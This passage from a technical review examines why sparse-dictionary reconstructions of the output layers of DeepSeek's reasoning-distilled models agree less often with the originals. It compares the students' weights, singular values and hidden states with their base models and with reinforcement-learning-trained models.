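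Model family and age are much harder to rule out. Both students are based on models released in 2024, while the other six models date from late 2025 or 2026. None of the eight is an undistilled model from 2024, so a change in pretraining between those dates could produce the same pattern as distillation.

Low agreement also occurs without DeepSeek's distillation. Gemma-4-E4B reaches only 74 per cent, and Gemma-4-E2B does far worse. In *Learning to Read Out*, He and colleagues rebuilt the output layers of Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B, open models from 2023 without any reasoning training, and the top token matched in 70 and 69 per cent of cases. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the distilled models, because the Pythia dictionaries had to fit 32 training checkpoints at once and were trained without a logit loss, and the test text was in English, Russian and Chinese. But they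 show that an ordinary model can produce agreement around this level when the dictionary recipe is less favourable.

Another possible cause is a shortage of dictionary features relative to the vocabulary. The published figures point the other way:

| Model | Output rows | Features per row | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 248,320 | 0.26 | 88.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 248,320 | 0.53 | 90.0% |
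| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 152,064 | 0.75 | 76.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 131,072 | 1.00 | 90.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 128,256 | 1.02 | 75.4% |

Both students have more features per row (the dictionary's total number of features divided by the number of tokens) than the Qwen3.5 models, and the Llama student has about as many as Ministral. Doubling both the dictionary size and the number of active features narrowed the Llama student's gap to Ministral only from 16 to 15 points. The Qwen student's gap narrowed from 19 to 14 points, so a larger dictionary might help that model further.

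Tied weights don't explain the gap either. Ministral and Qwen3.5-2B both reach about 90 per cent, although Ministral's output layer is untied, like those of the two students, and Qwen3.5-2B's is tied.

The fitting text could matter in two ways, because He et al. used hidden states from Wikipedia passages in the WikiText-2 dataset both for the logit loss and to choose training rows. Half of the sampling favoured tokens that often appeared among the model's top eight predictions on those passages. Words that are common in reasoning traces but rare in an encyclopaedia, such as "wait" at the start of a sentence, would therefore get less training.

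This mismatch should make a dictionary work less well mainly when the model is writing out its reasoning. The published test used ordinary text, which is closer to the fitting text, so the mismatch is a poor explanation for the gap found there. Agreement could be even lower on reasoning traces.

They also chose the training recipe by comparing runs on Qwen3.5-9B, which might favour the Qwen3.5 family. But Ministral did slightly better than any Qwen3.5 model with the same recipe, so the recipe can also work well outside that family.

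Of these causes, distillation and the generation of the base model fit the published figures best, and those figures can't separate the two.

### Splitting a change in logits

Comparing a student with its own base model removes differences in family, age, vocabulary and dictionary width. It still leaves the question of whether a change in the predictions comes from the hidden states or the output layer. He and colleagues separate the two with an identity. If a hidden state changes from *h* to *h* + Δ*h* and a token's row from *w* to *w* + Δ*w*, then

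Δlogit = Δ*h* · *w* + *h* · Δ*w* + Δ*h* · Δ*w*

The terms are the effect of changing only the state, the effect of changing only the row, and the extra effect of changing both together. For example, suppose training moves the row for "so" from (1, 2) to (1, 2.5) and the state from (2, 1) to (2, 2). The logit rises from 4 to 7. The change in the state contributes 2, the change in the row contributes 0.5, and the joint term contributes the other 0.5.

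The same algebra applies to a dictionary's errors. If the hidden state changes from *h* to *h* + Δ*h* and the residual from *r* to *r* + Δ*r*, the logit error changes by Δ*h* · *r* + *h* · Δ*r* + Δ*h* · Δ*r*. A student's rebuilt layer can therefore predict worse because the student's hidden states align more closely with the old residuals, because the dictionary leaves different residuals on the student's rows, or because the two changes reinforce each other.

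An output-layer swap measures these parts directly. The researcher takes one checkpoint's final hidden states, after that checkpoint's final normalisation, and multiplies them by another checkpoint's output layer. Since the states stay fixed, any change in the logits comes from the output layer.

Swapping output layers does not reveal some differences between them. Adding the same vector to every row shifts all logits equally, so the margins and probabilities stay the same. Multiplying the whole layer by a positive number keeps the ranking the same but makes the probabilities more or less concentrated.

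### What swaps showed in pretraining

He and colleagues used swaps to study how Pythia's output layer develops during pretraining. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B's output layer gives "is" a higher logit than "are" after the prompt "The keys to the cabinet". The output layer from the end of training, applied to the same hidden state, gives the correct "are" the higher logit.

More generally, early output layers lag behind the hidden states. In tests on 173,229 next-token predictions from Wikipedia articles in nine languages, using the output layer from step 1,000 with hidden states from step 256 lowered the average prediction loss by 1.50 nats. Using the same output layer with hidden states from step 512 lowered the loss by 0.15 nats.

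The averages hide large differences between languages. For the step-256 states, the step-1,000 layer made English predictions 0.73 nats worse, and the best layer for English improved them by only 0.05 nats. English made up 2.3 per cent of the test tokens, so these results had little effect on the averages. A comparison of a distilled model with its base would also need separate results for each kind of text.

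A faulty checkpoint shows how swapping hidden states and output layers between checkpoints can locate a problem. With hidden states from step 47,000, the prediction loss was 2.50 nats using the output layer from step 102,000, 5.55 using the one from step 116,000, and 2.95 using the one from step 130,000. With hidden states from the end of training, the losses were 1.93, 4.06 and 1.78. Because the loss jumped with both sets of hidden states, the output layer from step 116,000 caused the jump.

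Swaps are harder to interpret when two layers use different coordinate frames. Rotating a network's hidden states and output rows together leaves every logit unchanged, but swapping output layers between the rotated and original versions would give nonsense. To check for this, the researchers used Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation or reflection that brings one layer's rows closest to the other's.

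On 320 prompts that required a singular or plural verb, the step-1,000 states of Pythia-1B were right 80.0 per cent of the time with their own output layer and 92.5 per cent with the final one. Matching the two layers' overall scale left this gain intact, and matching the lengths of individual rows lowered accuracy only to 92.2 per cent. After Procrustes alignment, accuracy fell to 56.6 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, but the early states' improvements in prediction loss remained after the same alignment.

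The fall shows that the verb result depended on how the final rows were oriented relative to the early states, not only on how the rows were arranged relative to each other. It doesn't prove that the original gain was an artefact. The early states and the final output layer come from the same training run, so they may share a coordinate frame well enough without alignment, and the added rotation may have destroyed a useful relation between them.

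A student starts with its base model's weights and trains on far less text than the base did, so its frame has probably rotated less than Pythia's between step 1,000 and the end of training. If aligning the frames substantially changed the results of a base-to-student swap, the swap would be weak evidence about either layer.

### A comparison that would separate the causes

The experiment would compare DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It would run each distilled model and its base on the same text, so that their hidden states correspond position by position. Their output rows correspond token by token, except for a few special tokens that the analysis could leave out.

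For each pair, the researcher would decode both sets of hidden states with both output layers, using the original and rebuilt versions of each layer. Comparing the two versions on the same states would show how well the rebuilt layer reproduces the original's predictions.

Within each pair, the dictionaries for all four output layers would need the same width, number of active features and training schedule. The hidden states for the logit loss should come equally from the base and the student. Otherwise, the dictionary would preserve one model's predictions better than the other's. A version trained without the logit loss would show whether this shared choice affects the result.

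Three seeds per output layer would require 12 dictionaries. At about 12 hours each, training them would take roughly 150 hours on a single graphics card. The six Qwen3.5-2B dictionaries have a spread of about four percentage points, so three seeds should be enough to detect an effect of 14 points, but not to establish an effect of only one or two.

The main results would support different causes:

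| Where top-1 agreement is low | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Already low for the base model's own states and output layer | Family, age or earlier training |
| With the student's output layer, for both sets of states | Changes in the output rows |
| With the student's states, for both output layers | Changes in the hidden states |
| Only with the student's states and output layer together | Joint change in states and rows |

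The result could also have more than one cause. If the base reached 82 per cent and the student 75, distillation would account for 7 points, and the rest of the gap to Ministral would come from differences that existed before distillation. If agreement fell only when one model's states were fed into the other model's output layer, the likely cause would be a mismatch between their coordinate frames. Measuring the prediction loss of the original output layers in these mixed combinations, with and without alignment, would test for that mismatch.

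If the student's states cause the fall in agreement, the researcher can find out why by comparing base and student cases with similar margins. If the difference disappears, the fall came from the student having more near ties. If it remains, the student's states probably point more towards the dictionary's errors, which the researcher can confirm by measuring *h* · (r_A − r_B) for the leading tokens.

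The full comparison should cover both web text and reasoning traces. If the gap appears on web text but vanishes on reasoning traces, that would support the idea that the students predict less confidently on text unlike their fine-tuning data. If the gap appears on both, unfamiliar text is not the main cause. To test the effect of the fitting text separately, the researcher would fit one set of dictionaries on hidden states from Wikipedia and another on hidden states from reasoning traces, then test both sets on each kind of text. If only the second set improved results on the traces, that would show that the choice of fitting text matters.

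If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had low agreement before distillation and Llama-3.1-8B did not, that would suggest the mathematical base model was a cause. Adding the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B would show whether the mathematical training or the wider Qwen2.5 family was responsible.

Half of the basic comparison can be done with existing dictionaries. He and colleagues have released the dictionaries for both students, including the row averages and lengths needed to rebuild the layers. Running the base models' hidden states through the students' original and rebuilt layers would show whether the low agreement depends on the students' states.

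A difference between base and student would still reflect everything in DeepSeek's fine-tuning, including about 200,000 samples that were not reasoning traces. Isolating the effect of the traces would require training another student from the same base on the same number of tokens of ordinary answers. Comparing Qwen3.5 with Qwen3.5-2B-Base, the version Qwen released from before post-training, would help show the effect of other kinds of post-training. If agreement fell in both DeepSeek pairs but not in the Qwen3.5 pair, post-training in general would be an unlikely cause.

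## Changes in the output weights: anisotropy, rank and size of update

If distillation made the rows of the output layer harder to copy, it must have changed them. A researcher can check this without running either model by comparing the student's output matrix with that of its base model. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, each matrix has about 545 million numbers and takes up roughly one gigabyte. Studies of the shape of output layers, and of how far different kinds of training move a model's weights, suggest what this comparison might find.

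### Measuring the shape of an output layer

Anisotropy is the degree to which a set of vectors concentrates in a few directions. One measure is the mean cosine over all pairs of rows, which is 1 if every row points the same way and close to 0 if the rows point in unrelated directions. Another is the top direction's share, the largest squared singular value divided by the sum of all squared singular values.

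The effective rank of a matrix is exp(−Σ_k p_k ln p_k), where p_k is the k-th singular value divided by the sum of all singular values. It equals the number of directions if all are equally strong, and approaches 1 if one dominates.

The toy model's rows are (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, −1), which have singular values √10 and √5:

| Toy output layer | Mean cosine | Top direction's share | Effective rank |
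|---|---|---|---|
| Original rows | 0.47 | 67% | 1.97 |
| With (8, 0) added to every row | 0.97 | 98% | 1.43 |
| With the average row subtracted | −0.40 | 95% | 1.62 |

Adding (8, 0) to every row doesn't change any margin or probability, but it makes the layer look far more anisotropic. The last line is the same for both versions because subtracting the average removes anything that all rows share. He and colleagues also subtract a shared offset from the rows before applying their dictionaries. A comparison between a student and its base should therefore subtract the average row first, or it may pick up a change that affects neither the predictions nor the dictionary.

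Any remaining anisotropy makes the rows easier for a dictionary to copy, because a few directions account for most of their variation, but it also means that a copy can leave out a weak direction with almost no loss of row explained variance. In the toy model, a copy that keeps only the stronger direction captures 95 per cent of the variation among the rows. For the hidden state (2, 1), however, it gives "wait" a logit of 4.08 and "so" a logit of 4.55, when the true values are 5 and 4. The copy ranks the wrong token first because this hidden state points mostly along the direction that was left out. A higher effective rank makes the rows harder to copy, because the same 256 features per row have to cover more directions.

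Overlap between rows is how close each row is to its nearest neighbour. Every row can have a very close neighbour even when the mean cosine is near zero. Suppose two rows have length 1 after the average is subtracted, and their cosine is *c*. The squared length of their difference is 2(1 − *c*). If a dictionary's row explained variance is *R*, and its errors in the two rows are independent, the squared length of the error in their difference averages 2(1 − *R*). The error is therefore typically longer than the difference when *c* is above *R*, which is 0.888 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Ministral-3-8B. This threshold is rough, because a dictionary probably makes similar errors in similar rows, and these partly cancel in the difference.

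If distillation moved many rows closer to their neighbours, top-1 agreement could fall while row explained variance stayed the same. This explanation would fit the Llama student's results, but testing it requires comparing the nearest-neighbour cosines of the student and its base.

Near twins are common. In six models, *Kronecker Embeddings* found that the nearest neighbours of a word such as "run" were mostly the same word with a capital letter, a leading space or leading punctuation. In DeepSeek-V3-Base, the five nearest neighbours were all variants of this kind, rather than "running" or "ran". The study used input matrices, but Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and SmolLM2-135M have tied weights, so the result also describes their output layers.

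### Do these measures predict anything useful?

The main evidence comes from *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, in which Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models and measured their output layers. The models had 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings and saw 8 to 128 billion tokens. The researchers varied the batch size, learning rate and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero).

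The best models usually had a high effective rank, but so did many poor ones. Among 28-million-parameter models with nearly the same prediction loss, effective rank ranged from about 40 to 80 per cent of its maximum. Among 4-million-parameter models, it ranged from 10 to 80 per cent. Mean cosine varied with effective rank, so it added little information. A third measure, isotropy, describes how evenly the rows spread over the layer's principal directions. It varied little and was largely unrelated to the other two.

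Earlier studies of the Pythia models had linked low effective rank to a decline in small models' performance late in training. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter model that matched Pythia-14M except for the arrangement of its attention layers. Pythia-14M's effective rank dropped sharply as its loss worsened near the end of training, but the new model had neither problem. A second version, trained on fewer tokens with a small batch, ended up with a low effective rank but didn't get worse, so low rank alone is not enough to cause the decline.

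Effective rank mostly reflected how the models were trained. Larger batches raised it and weaker weight decay lowered it, without consistent effects on performance. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore advise comparing these measures only between models with matched training settings. The eight models with published dictionaries don't have matched settings, which is another reason to compare each student with its own base.

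Effective rank was most useful for predicting damage from quantisation, which stores a trained model's weights in fewer bits. Quantisation badly degraded models with a collapsed output layer. Some 4-million-parameter models trained with weak weight decay performed well before quantisation despite a very low effective rank, but much worse afterwards. Quantisation resembles rebuilding an output layer from a dictionary, since both replace exact weights with approximate ones. But quantisation changed the inner layers too, and the effect was less consistent in the 75-million-parameter models.

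A high effective rank doesn't prevent a good dictionary fit. Qwen3.5-9B's rows spread over so many directions that 256 shared ones reconstruct them poorly, but the sparse dictionary reconstructs them well because it can use different features for each row. Its fit depends more on how many directions each token needs than on how many the whole vocabulary uses, which is what effective rank describes.

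*Kronecker Embeddings* reports that GPT-OSS-120B's input matrix is about 60 times more anisotropic than that of the next of the six models. This figure can't be assumed to hold for the output layer, and Miyashita's measurements suggest that it doesn't. If all of GPT-OSS-120B's output rows shared one strong direction, any 20 of them would have a high average cosine. The groups of 20 that Miyashita selected should be closer together than random rows, but their average cosine was only 0.14, the lowest of the three models tested.

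Distillation could plausibly increase anisotropy by moving the rows of rare tokens in the same direction. Fine-tuning moves the rows of all tokens except the correct one away from the hidden state, so the row of a token that almost never appears in the training text moves away almost every time. Because hidden states tend to share a common direction, the rows of rare tokens all move the same way. Kulkarni and colleagues describe this as a prominent hypothesis about pretraining. DeepSeek's fine-tuning data was mostly mathematics and code, and the company discarded traces that mixed languages, so the rows of many foreign-language tokens may have drifted together. Subtracting the average row would not remove this drift, because only part of the vocabulary would share it. The drift would have little effect on top-1 agreement on English text, where those tokens are rarely close to ranking first.

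### How far each training route moves the weights

Supervised fine-tuning changes a model's weights far more than reinforcement learning does. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured the size of the difference between each trained model's weights and its base model's. Their distillation example compares R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the two students, with its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

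| Training method | Average size of update | Share in the strongest direction |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 21.24 | 12.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.75 | 7.7% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% |

In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher corrects it. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Both produce much smaller updates than ordinary distillation, so imitating a teacher doesn't by itself require a large change. Updates are smaller when the training text comes from the model itself or when the loss limits how far its probabilities can drift, and neither was the case in DeepSeek's distillation.

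The update sizes are lengths, so they depend on how large the matrices are. In a square matrix as wide as the Qwen student's hidden state (3,584 dimensions), an update of 21.24 changes a typical weight by about 0.006, and an update of 0.01 changes it by about 0.000003.

The table is more reliable on which method moved the weights further than on how much further. It implies that distillation moved them about 2,000 times as far as reinforcement learning, but elsewhere Cai and colleagues put the gap at one to two orders of magnitude. The methods also started from different base models and used different data, and in Cai and colleagues' own runs the learning rate was ten times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning.

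A second measure counts the weights that did not change. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared released checkpoints stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. A stored weight changes only if the update is larger than about 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of its value. In R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest of DeepSeek's students, only 2.8 per cent of the weights were unchanged from the base model. Across 12 models trained with reinforcement learning, the share ranged from 36 to 92 per cent.

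The two best-matched models both started from Qwen3-14B-Base and reached similar scores in mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning left 18.8 per cent of the base model's weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 68.3 per cent unchanged. Reinforcement learning applied to the distilled student R1-Distill-Qwen-7B left 61.7 per cent of its weights unchanged.

These counts make reinforcement learning look more selective than it is. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the weights that had seemed untouched changed too. At the lower rate, the updates to those weights had been too small to alter their stored values.

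For the smallest student, the count gives indirect evidence about the output layer, which has 151,936 rows of 1,536 numbers, or about 15 per cent of the model's 1.54 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues define their measure over all parameters. If they applied it that way, at least four-fifths of the output layer changed, even if every unchanged weight was in that layer. That would mean DeepSeek did not freeze the layer, but the count treats a change of one bfloat16 step the same as a large one.

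### Singular values barely move under reinforcement learning

Large updates could still leave a matrix's overall shape intact. Zhu and colleagues tested this in *The Path Not Taken* with two measures. The first is the normalised shift in the singular values, ‖σ(W₊) − σ(W₀)‖ / ‖σ(W₀)‖, where W₀ is the base matrix, W₊ the trained one and σ the list of singular values. The second is the angles between the two matrices' leading singular directions. In Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and the 1.5-billion-parameter student, reinforcement learning barely changed the singular values and rotated the leading directions only slightly. Supervised fine-tuning changed both much more.

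Zhu and a partly different team measured the effect in *ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026). They followed one model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, through distillation, which produced R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and then through more than 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Distillation made the singular values markedly smaller. The norm of the change in the singular values averaged about 32 per cent of the norm of the whole update for distillation, and about 2 per cent for reinforcement learning.

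A random update would also give a figure of about 2 per cent, so this figure is not evidence that reinforcement learning protects the singular values. A square matrix with 1,536 rows has more than two million weights but only 1,536 singular values, so a small random change puts about 1/1,536 of its squared length into them, or 2.6 per cent of its length. Zhu and colleagues corrected for this with a ratio that equals 1 for a random update. Averaged by type of matrix, the ratio was between 1.02 and 1.35 for reinforcement learning and between 89 and 1,364 for distillation. Distillation therefore changes the singular values far more than the size of its update alone would explain.

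To rule out the different starting points as the cause, they compared two 14-billion-parameter models built on the same base, Qwen2.5-14B, one distilled and one trained with reinforcement learning. The distilled model's singular values shifted by about 1 per cent of the base matrix's norm in most types of matrix, and by about 40 per cent in the attention output matrices. The reinforcement-learning model's singular values shifted by about 0.0006 per cent. The comparison covered the seven attention and MLP matrices in each layer, but not the output layer.

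We can't assume that the output layer would show the same contrast. It is a much taller matrix than the others, with 152,064 rows in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so a small random update would change its singular values by only about 0.26 per cent of the update's norm. Thousands of rows could change substantially before the change became visible in the singular values.

The token with the highest logit can also change while the singular values stay the same. Swapping the toy model's rows for "wait" and "so" leaves the singular values, the mean cosine and the effective rank unchanged, and a dictionary would reconstruct the new layer just as well. But for the hidden state (2, 1), "so" would now have the highest logit.

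Unchanged singular values do not guarantee that a dictionary will fit equally well. For example, if four tokens have the rows (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), a dictionary that allows one feature per row needs two features. Mixing the first and third rows by a 45-degree rotation turns them into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The singular values do not change, but the dictionary now needs four features. This matters because reinforcement learning changes how rows combine the singular directions, even when the singular values stay the same.

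### Do long runs of reinforcement learning break the pattern?

In the longest run that Zhu and colleagues analysed in *ISO*, the singular values had shifted by about 0.01 per cent of the base matrix's length after more than 3,000 steps. In a separate run, they checked the weights every 10 steps up to step 190 and found no temporary shift in the singular values. A long enough run could in principle still move the singular values a long way, since the limit on their total change grows with every step.

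Longer training runs changed more of the weights. Two long runs from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B left 38.4 and 36.3 per cent of the weights unchanged, compared with 45.5 to 53.8 per cent for three other runs from the same model. The long runs also used more varied data, so length may not be the only reason.

The starting model matters as well. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging*, reduced each reinforcement-learning update to its strongest directions and then kept only the part that lay within the base model's own leading singular directions. They looked for the smallest share of directions that preserved the gains:

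| Starting model | Share of directions kept | AIME 2024 before training | After full training | With the reduced update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1% | 31.7% | 40.3% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10% | 72.5% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| OLMo-3-32B-Think (DPO) | 1% | 74.5% | 79.6% | 78.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Base | 30% | 22.1% | 50.2% | 49.0% |

OLMo-3-7B-Base was the only one of the four models without earlier post-training, and it needed by far the largest share. Most of the evidence that reinforcement learning makes small, tidy changes comes from models that could already reason. Teaching a base model to reason with reinforcement learning may disturb more of its structure, though a single model is weak evidence for this.

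Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the small changes in the singular values contribute to the gains from training. Restoring a trained model's original singular values preserved most of its gains, and training with the singular values held fixed worked at least as well as ordinary training. Training only the singular values produced little improvement.

One of their experiments did include the output layer. They merged models specialised in coding, tool use and long documents, all trained by reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and gave every merged matrix the base model's singular values. The merged model scored between 99.5 and 106 per cent of each specialist's average in that specialist's field. A model can therefore keep skills gained from reinforcement learning when its output layer has the base model's singular values. They did not run the same test on skills gained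 by distillation.

### A small part of an update can do most of the work

The size of an update is a poor guide to its effect. Cai and colleagues kept only the strongest direction of each matrix's update, scaled it to the length of the full update and added it to the base model. With reinforcement learning, this matched the trained model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, even though that direction made up only 19.3 per cent of the update's length. With reasoning distillation, the same procedure reached only 1.5 per cent of the student's accuracy, and keeping 90 per cent of the directions recovered only 23 per cent.

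The figure of 1.5 per cent is partly a result of the method. Stretching the strongest direction to full length multiplies it by about 8 for the distilled model, whose update was already large. The edit probably broke the model, since it now solves almost nothing, so the test may understate how much that direction contributes. The result at 90 per cent is stronger evidence, and suggests that the student's gains depend on many weak directions together.

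Zhang and colleagues' results with reduced updates are compatible with a result from *ISO* that seems to contradict them. In a vision-language model, Zhu and colleagues cut each matrix to its strongest 90 per cent of directions and tried to reproduce the effect of two rounds of reinforcement learning by recombining only the base model's directions. This left a median of 87 per cent of the change unexplained. However, Zhu and colleagues measured distance, while Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy. The part of an update inside the base model's leading directions can produce most of the gain even when most of the update lies outside them.

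For a dictionary, the number of directions in the update matters more than the update's size. Suppose training changed each output row from w_v to w_v + c_v d, where the direction d is the same for the whole vocabulary and the amount c_v varies by token. Adding d to the base model's dictionary as a single new feature would then describe every change exactly, however large the changes were. If the update spread over hundreds of directions, a few new features would not be enough, and a dictionary of the same size would lose accuracy elsewhere. The inner matrices of distilled models resemble the second case. If the output layer does too, distillation could lower row explained variance even if each row changed only modestly.

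A researcher could also test this directly by subtracting the base's output layer from the student's, removing the average change, and computing the singular values of what remains. The same subtraction would show which tokens' rows changed most. Cai and colleagues found that words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alright" were typical of the places where a reinforcement-trained model's choice differed from its base's first choice. They also found that distilled and fine-tuned models differed from their bases much more often. The rows for words like "Wait" are therefore natural candidates for large changes.

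Of these studies, the one by Cai and colleagues comes closest to comparing a distilled model's output layer with its base model's. It uses the right pair of models but reports only the average size of the update and a plot of the token embeddings. In the plot, some tokens of the distilled model lie far from their original positions, whereas tokens of models trained with reinforcement learning barely move. However, the plot shows the input embeddings, which are separate from the output matrix in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. It also uses t-SNE, which places similar points near each other but doesn't preserve distances, so it can't show how far a row moved. None of these measurements isolates the output rows of a distilled model.

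### The matrix that feeds the output layer

Distillation can also change the predictions through the last hidden state, and one matrix just below the output layer seems especially important for this. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) found that R1-distilled models depend unusually heavily on the up-projection in the last layer's MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token position separately. Quantising only that matrix to 3 bits, which leaves eight possible values for each weight within a group, lowered average accuracy by 16.3 per cent. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the matrix has about 59 million weights, or 0.7 per cent of the model.

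In Qwen and Llama models, the MLP multiplies its input by two matrices side by side. The up-projection produces a long list of values, and the gate projection produces a list of the same length that determines how much of each value passes through. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A third matrix, the down-projection, turns the result back into a vector of the hidden state's size, and the model adds this vector to the hidden state:

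*h*_new = *h* + W_down (g(W_gate *x*) ⊙ W_up *x*)

Here *x* is a rescaled copy of the hidden state *h*, g is a smooth non-linear function and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. In the last layer, only the final normalisation comes between *h*_new and the output layer.

Suppose the toy model's hidden state is (1, 2) before this step, so "so" is ahead of "wait". One entry of the MLP has an up value of 2 and a gate value of 0.5, and its column in the down-projection is (1, −1). It adds 2 × 0.5 × (1, −1) = (1, −1) to the state. The new state is (2, 1), which puts "wait" ahead by 1 logit. If quantisation changes the up value from 2 to 1.5, the state becomes (1.75, 1.25) and the lead falls to 0.5. If the up value drops below 1, "so" is ahead again. Later layers can partly compensate for such an error in an earlier layer, but an error in the last layer goes straight into the logits.

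A change to the up-projection could therefore lower a student's top-1 agreement without altering any output row. The quantisation result shows only that the student relies on the up-projection. Testing whether distillation is responsible would require putting the base's up-projection into the student, or the reverse, and measuring the change in the final hidden states and the dictionary's logit errors.

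## Changes in hidden states and features

Distillation could also lower a student's top-1 agreement by changing its hidden states, even if its output rows stayed the same. Some researchers have measured the overall similarity of hidden states before and after reasoning training, while others have used sparse autoencoders to look for features that appear, disappear or change in strength.

### What CKA measures

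The usual measure of overall similarity is centred kernel alignment (CKA). A researcher runs the same *n* inputs through both models, puts the hidden states from one layer into two matrices X and Y with one row per input, and subtracts the average row from each matrix. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 1 if the inputs have the same arrangement relative to one another in both models, and 0 if the two sets of states are uncorrelated.

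CKA can't detect some changes in hidden states that greatly affect the output layer's predictions. Rotating every hidden state by 90 degrees turns the toy model's state (2, 1) into (−1, 2), which changes the top token from "wait" to "so". The CKA between the original and rotated states is still exactly 1.

CKA also gives little weight to directions in which the states vary little. Suppose the states spread ten times as far along one direction as along another, and training replaces every value in the second direction with an unrelated one of similar size. CKA would still be 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999, even though half of the coordinates had been replaced.

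Small samples can inflate the score. With 200 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated sets of random vectors spread evenly in all directions would score about 0.95. This bias is smaller for real hidden states because they concentrate in fewer directions.

### Similarity before and after training

*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) measured CKA for three models of about 8 billion parameters at the base stage, after further training, and then after reinforcement learning. The further training, a stage the paper calls mid-training, used about 27 billion tokens per model, including written reasoning in mathematics, code and science. The test inputs came from Wikipedia, C4 web text and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

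| Model | Lowest CKA, mid-trained to RL | Lowest reported CKA, base to mid-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-8B | 0.9997 | 0.63 (last layer, mathematics) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9996 | 0.71 (layer 29, web text) |
| Nemotron-H-8B | 0.9993 | 0.41 (layer 48, mathematics) |

Reinforcement learning barely changed the similarity at any layer, which fits the small weight updates that other studies found. Nearly all of the change came from mid-training, and its size and location varied between models. Runwal and colleagues describe the drop in Granite as a change in the "output layer", but they mean the last transformer layer, not the matrix with one row per token.

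They averaged the hidden states over all tokens in each input before computing CKA. This could hide a change that affects only a few positions, such as those just before a model writes "wait".

The mid-training figures are more relevant to DeepSeek's students than the reinforcement-learning figures. The students received no reinforcement learning, and distillation, like mid-training, raises the probability of text that the model did not write itself. Llama-3.1-8B is also the base model of R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Its hidden states changed most on C4, although CKA recovered to about 0.90 at the last layer. C4 supplied most of the margins in He and colleagues' main coverage test.

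Mid-training is a rough stand-in for distillation because it used two to three times as many tokens as DeepSeek's fine-tuning and its data included ordinary web text and code.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to similar accuracy on a new task, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They then compared each copy's hidden states with the original model's on random Wikipedia paragraphs. The similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. These scores use CKNNA, a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both models, so they aren't comparable with the figures from *PRISM*.

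The result may bear directly on distillation, but Shenfeld and colleagues don't say which task the two similarity scores come from. For the mathematics task, the supervised copies learned from one correct DeepSeek-R1 answer per problem, which is reasoning distillation on a small scale. For the science task, they learned from answers written by GPT-4o.

Their other experiments suggest that the source of the training text matters more than the training algorithm. When a model generated its own answers and trained only on the correct ones, it forgot roughly as little as under ordinary reinforcement learning. A small image-classification network given supervised training on the outputs of an RL-trained teacher also matched the teacher's balance between learning and forgetting. A student should therefore drift less if its base model already writes somewhat like the teacher. DeepSeek's students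 probably started out writing very differently from their teacher. In *PRISM*, Llama-3.1-8B's answers to mathematics problems had a median length of 158 tokens before mid-training, while DeepSeek's fine-tuning samples averaged 5,355.

Runwal and colleagues also measured confidence, which matters here because near ties between tokens could lower top-1 agreement. On Llama-3.1-8B's own answers to mathematics problems, the average negative log-probability per token fell from 0.758 to 0.377 after mid-training and to 0.267 after reinforcement learning. This means the geometric mean probability per token rose from 47 to 69 and then 77 per cent. Near ties should therefore be rarer when a trained model writes out its reasoning, although some of the rise may come from longer answers with more predictable words. They did not measure confidence on web text, where the same training could still lower it.

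### Outlier channels

Hidden states are spread unevenly. In *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*, Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied channels (individual dimensions of the hidden state) whose average activation is unusually far from zero. They selected a channel if the absolute value of its average activation exceeded the median by more than six times the median absolute deviation.

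In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rule selected about 4 per cent of the channels. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text (the exponential of its average prediction loss, so lower is better) was 8.8 with all channels in place. Removing the selected channels raised it to 3.9 million, while removing the same number of other channels raised it to 31. The model therefore depends on the selected channels to produce ordinary text.

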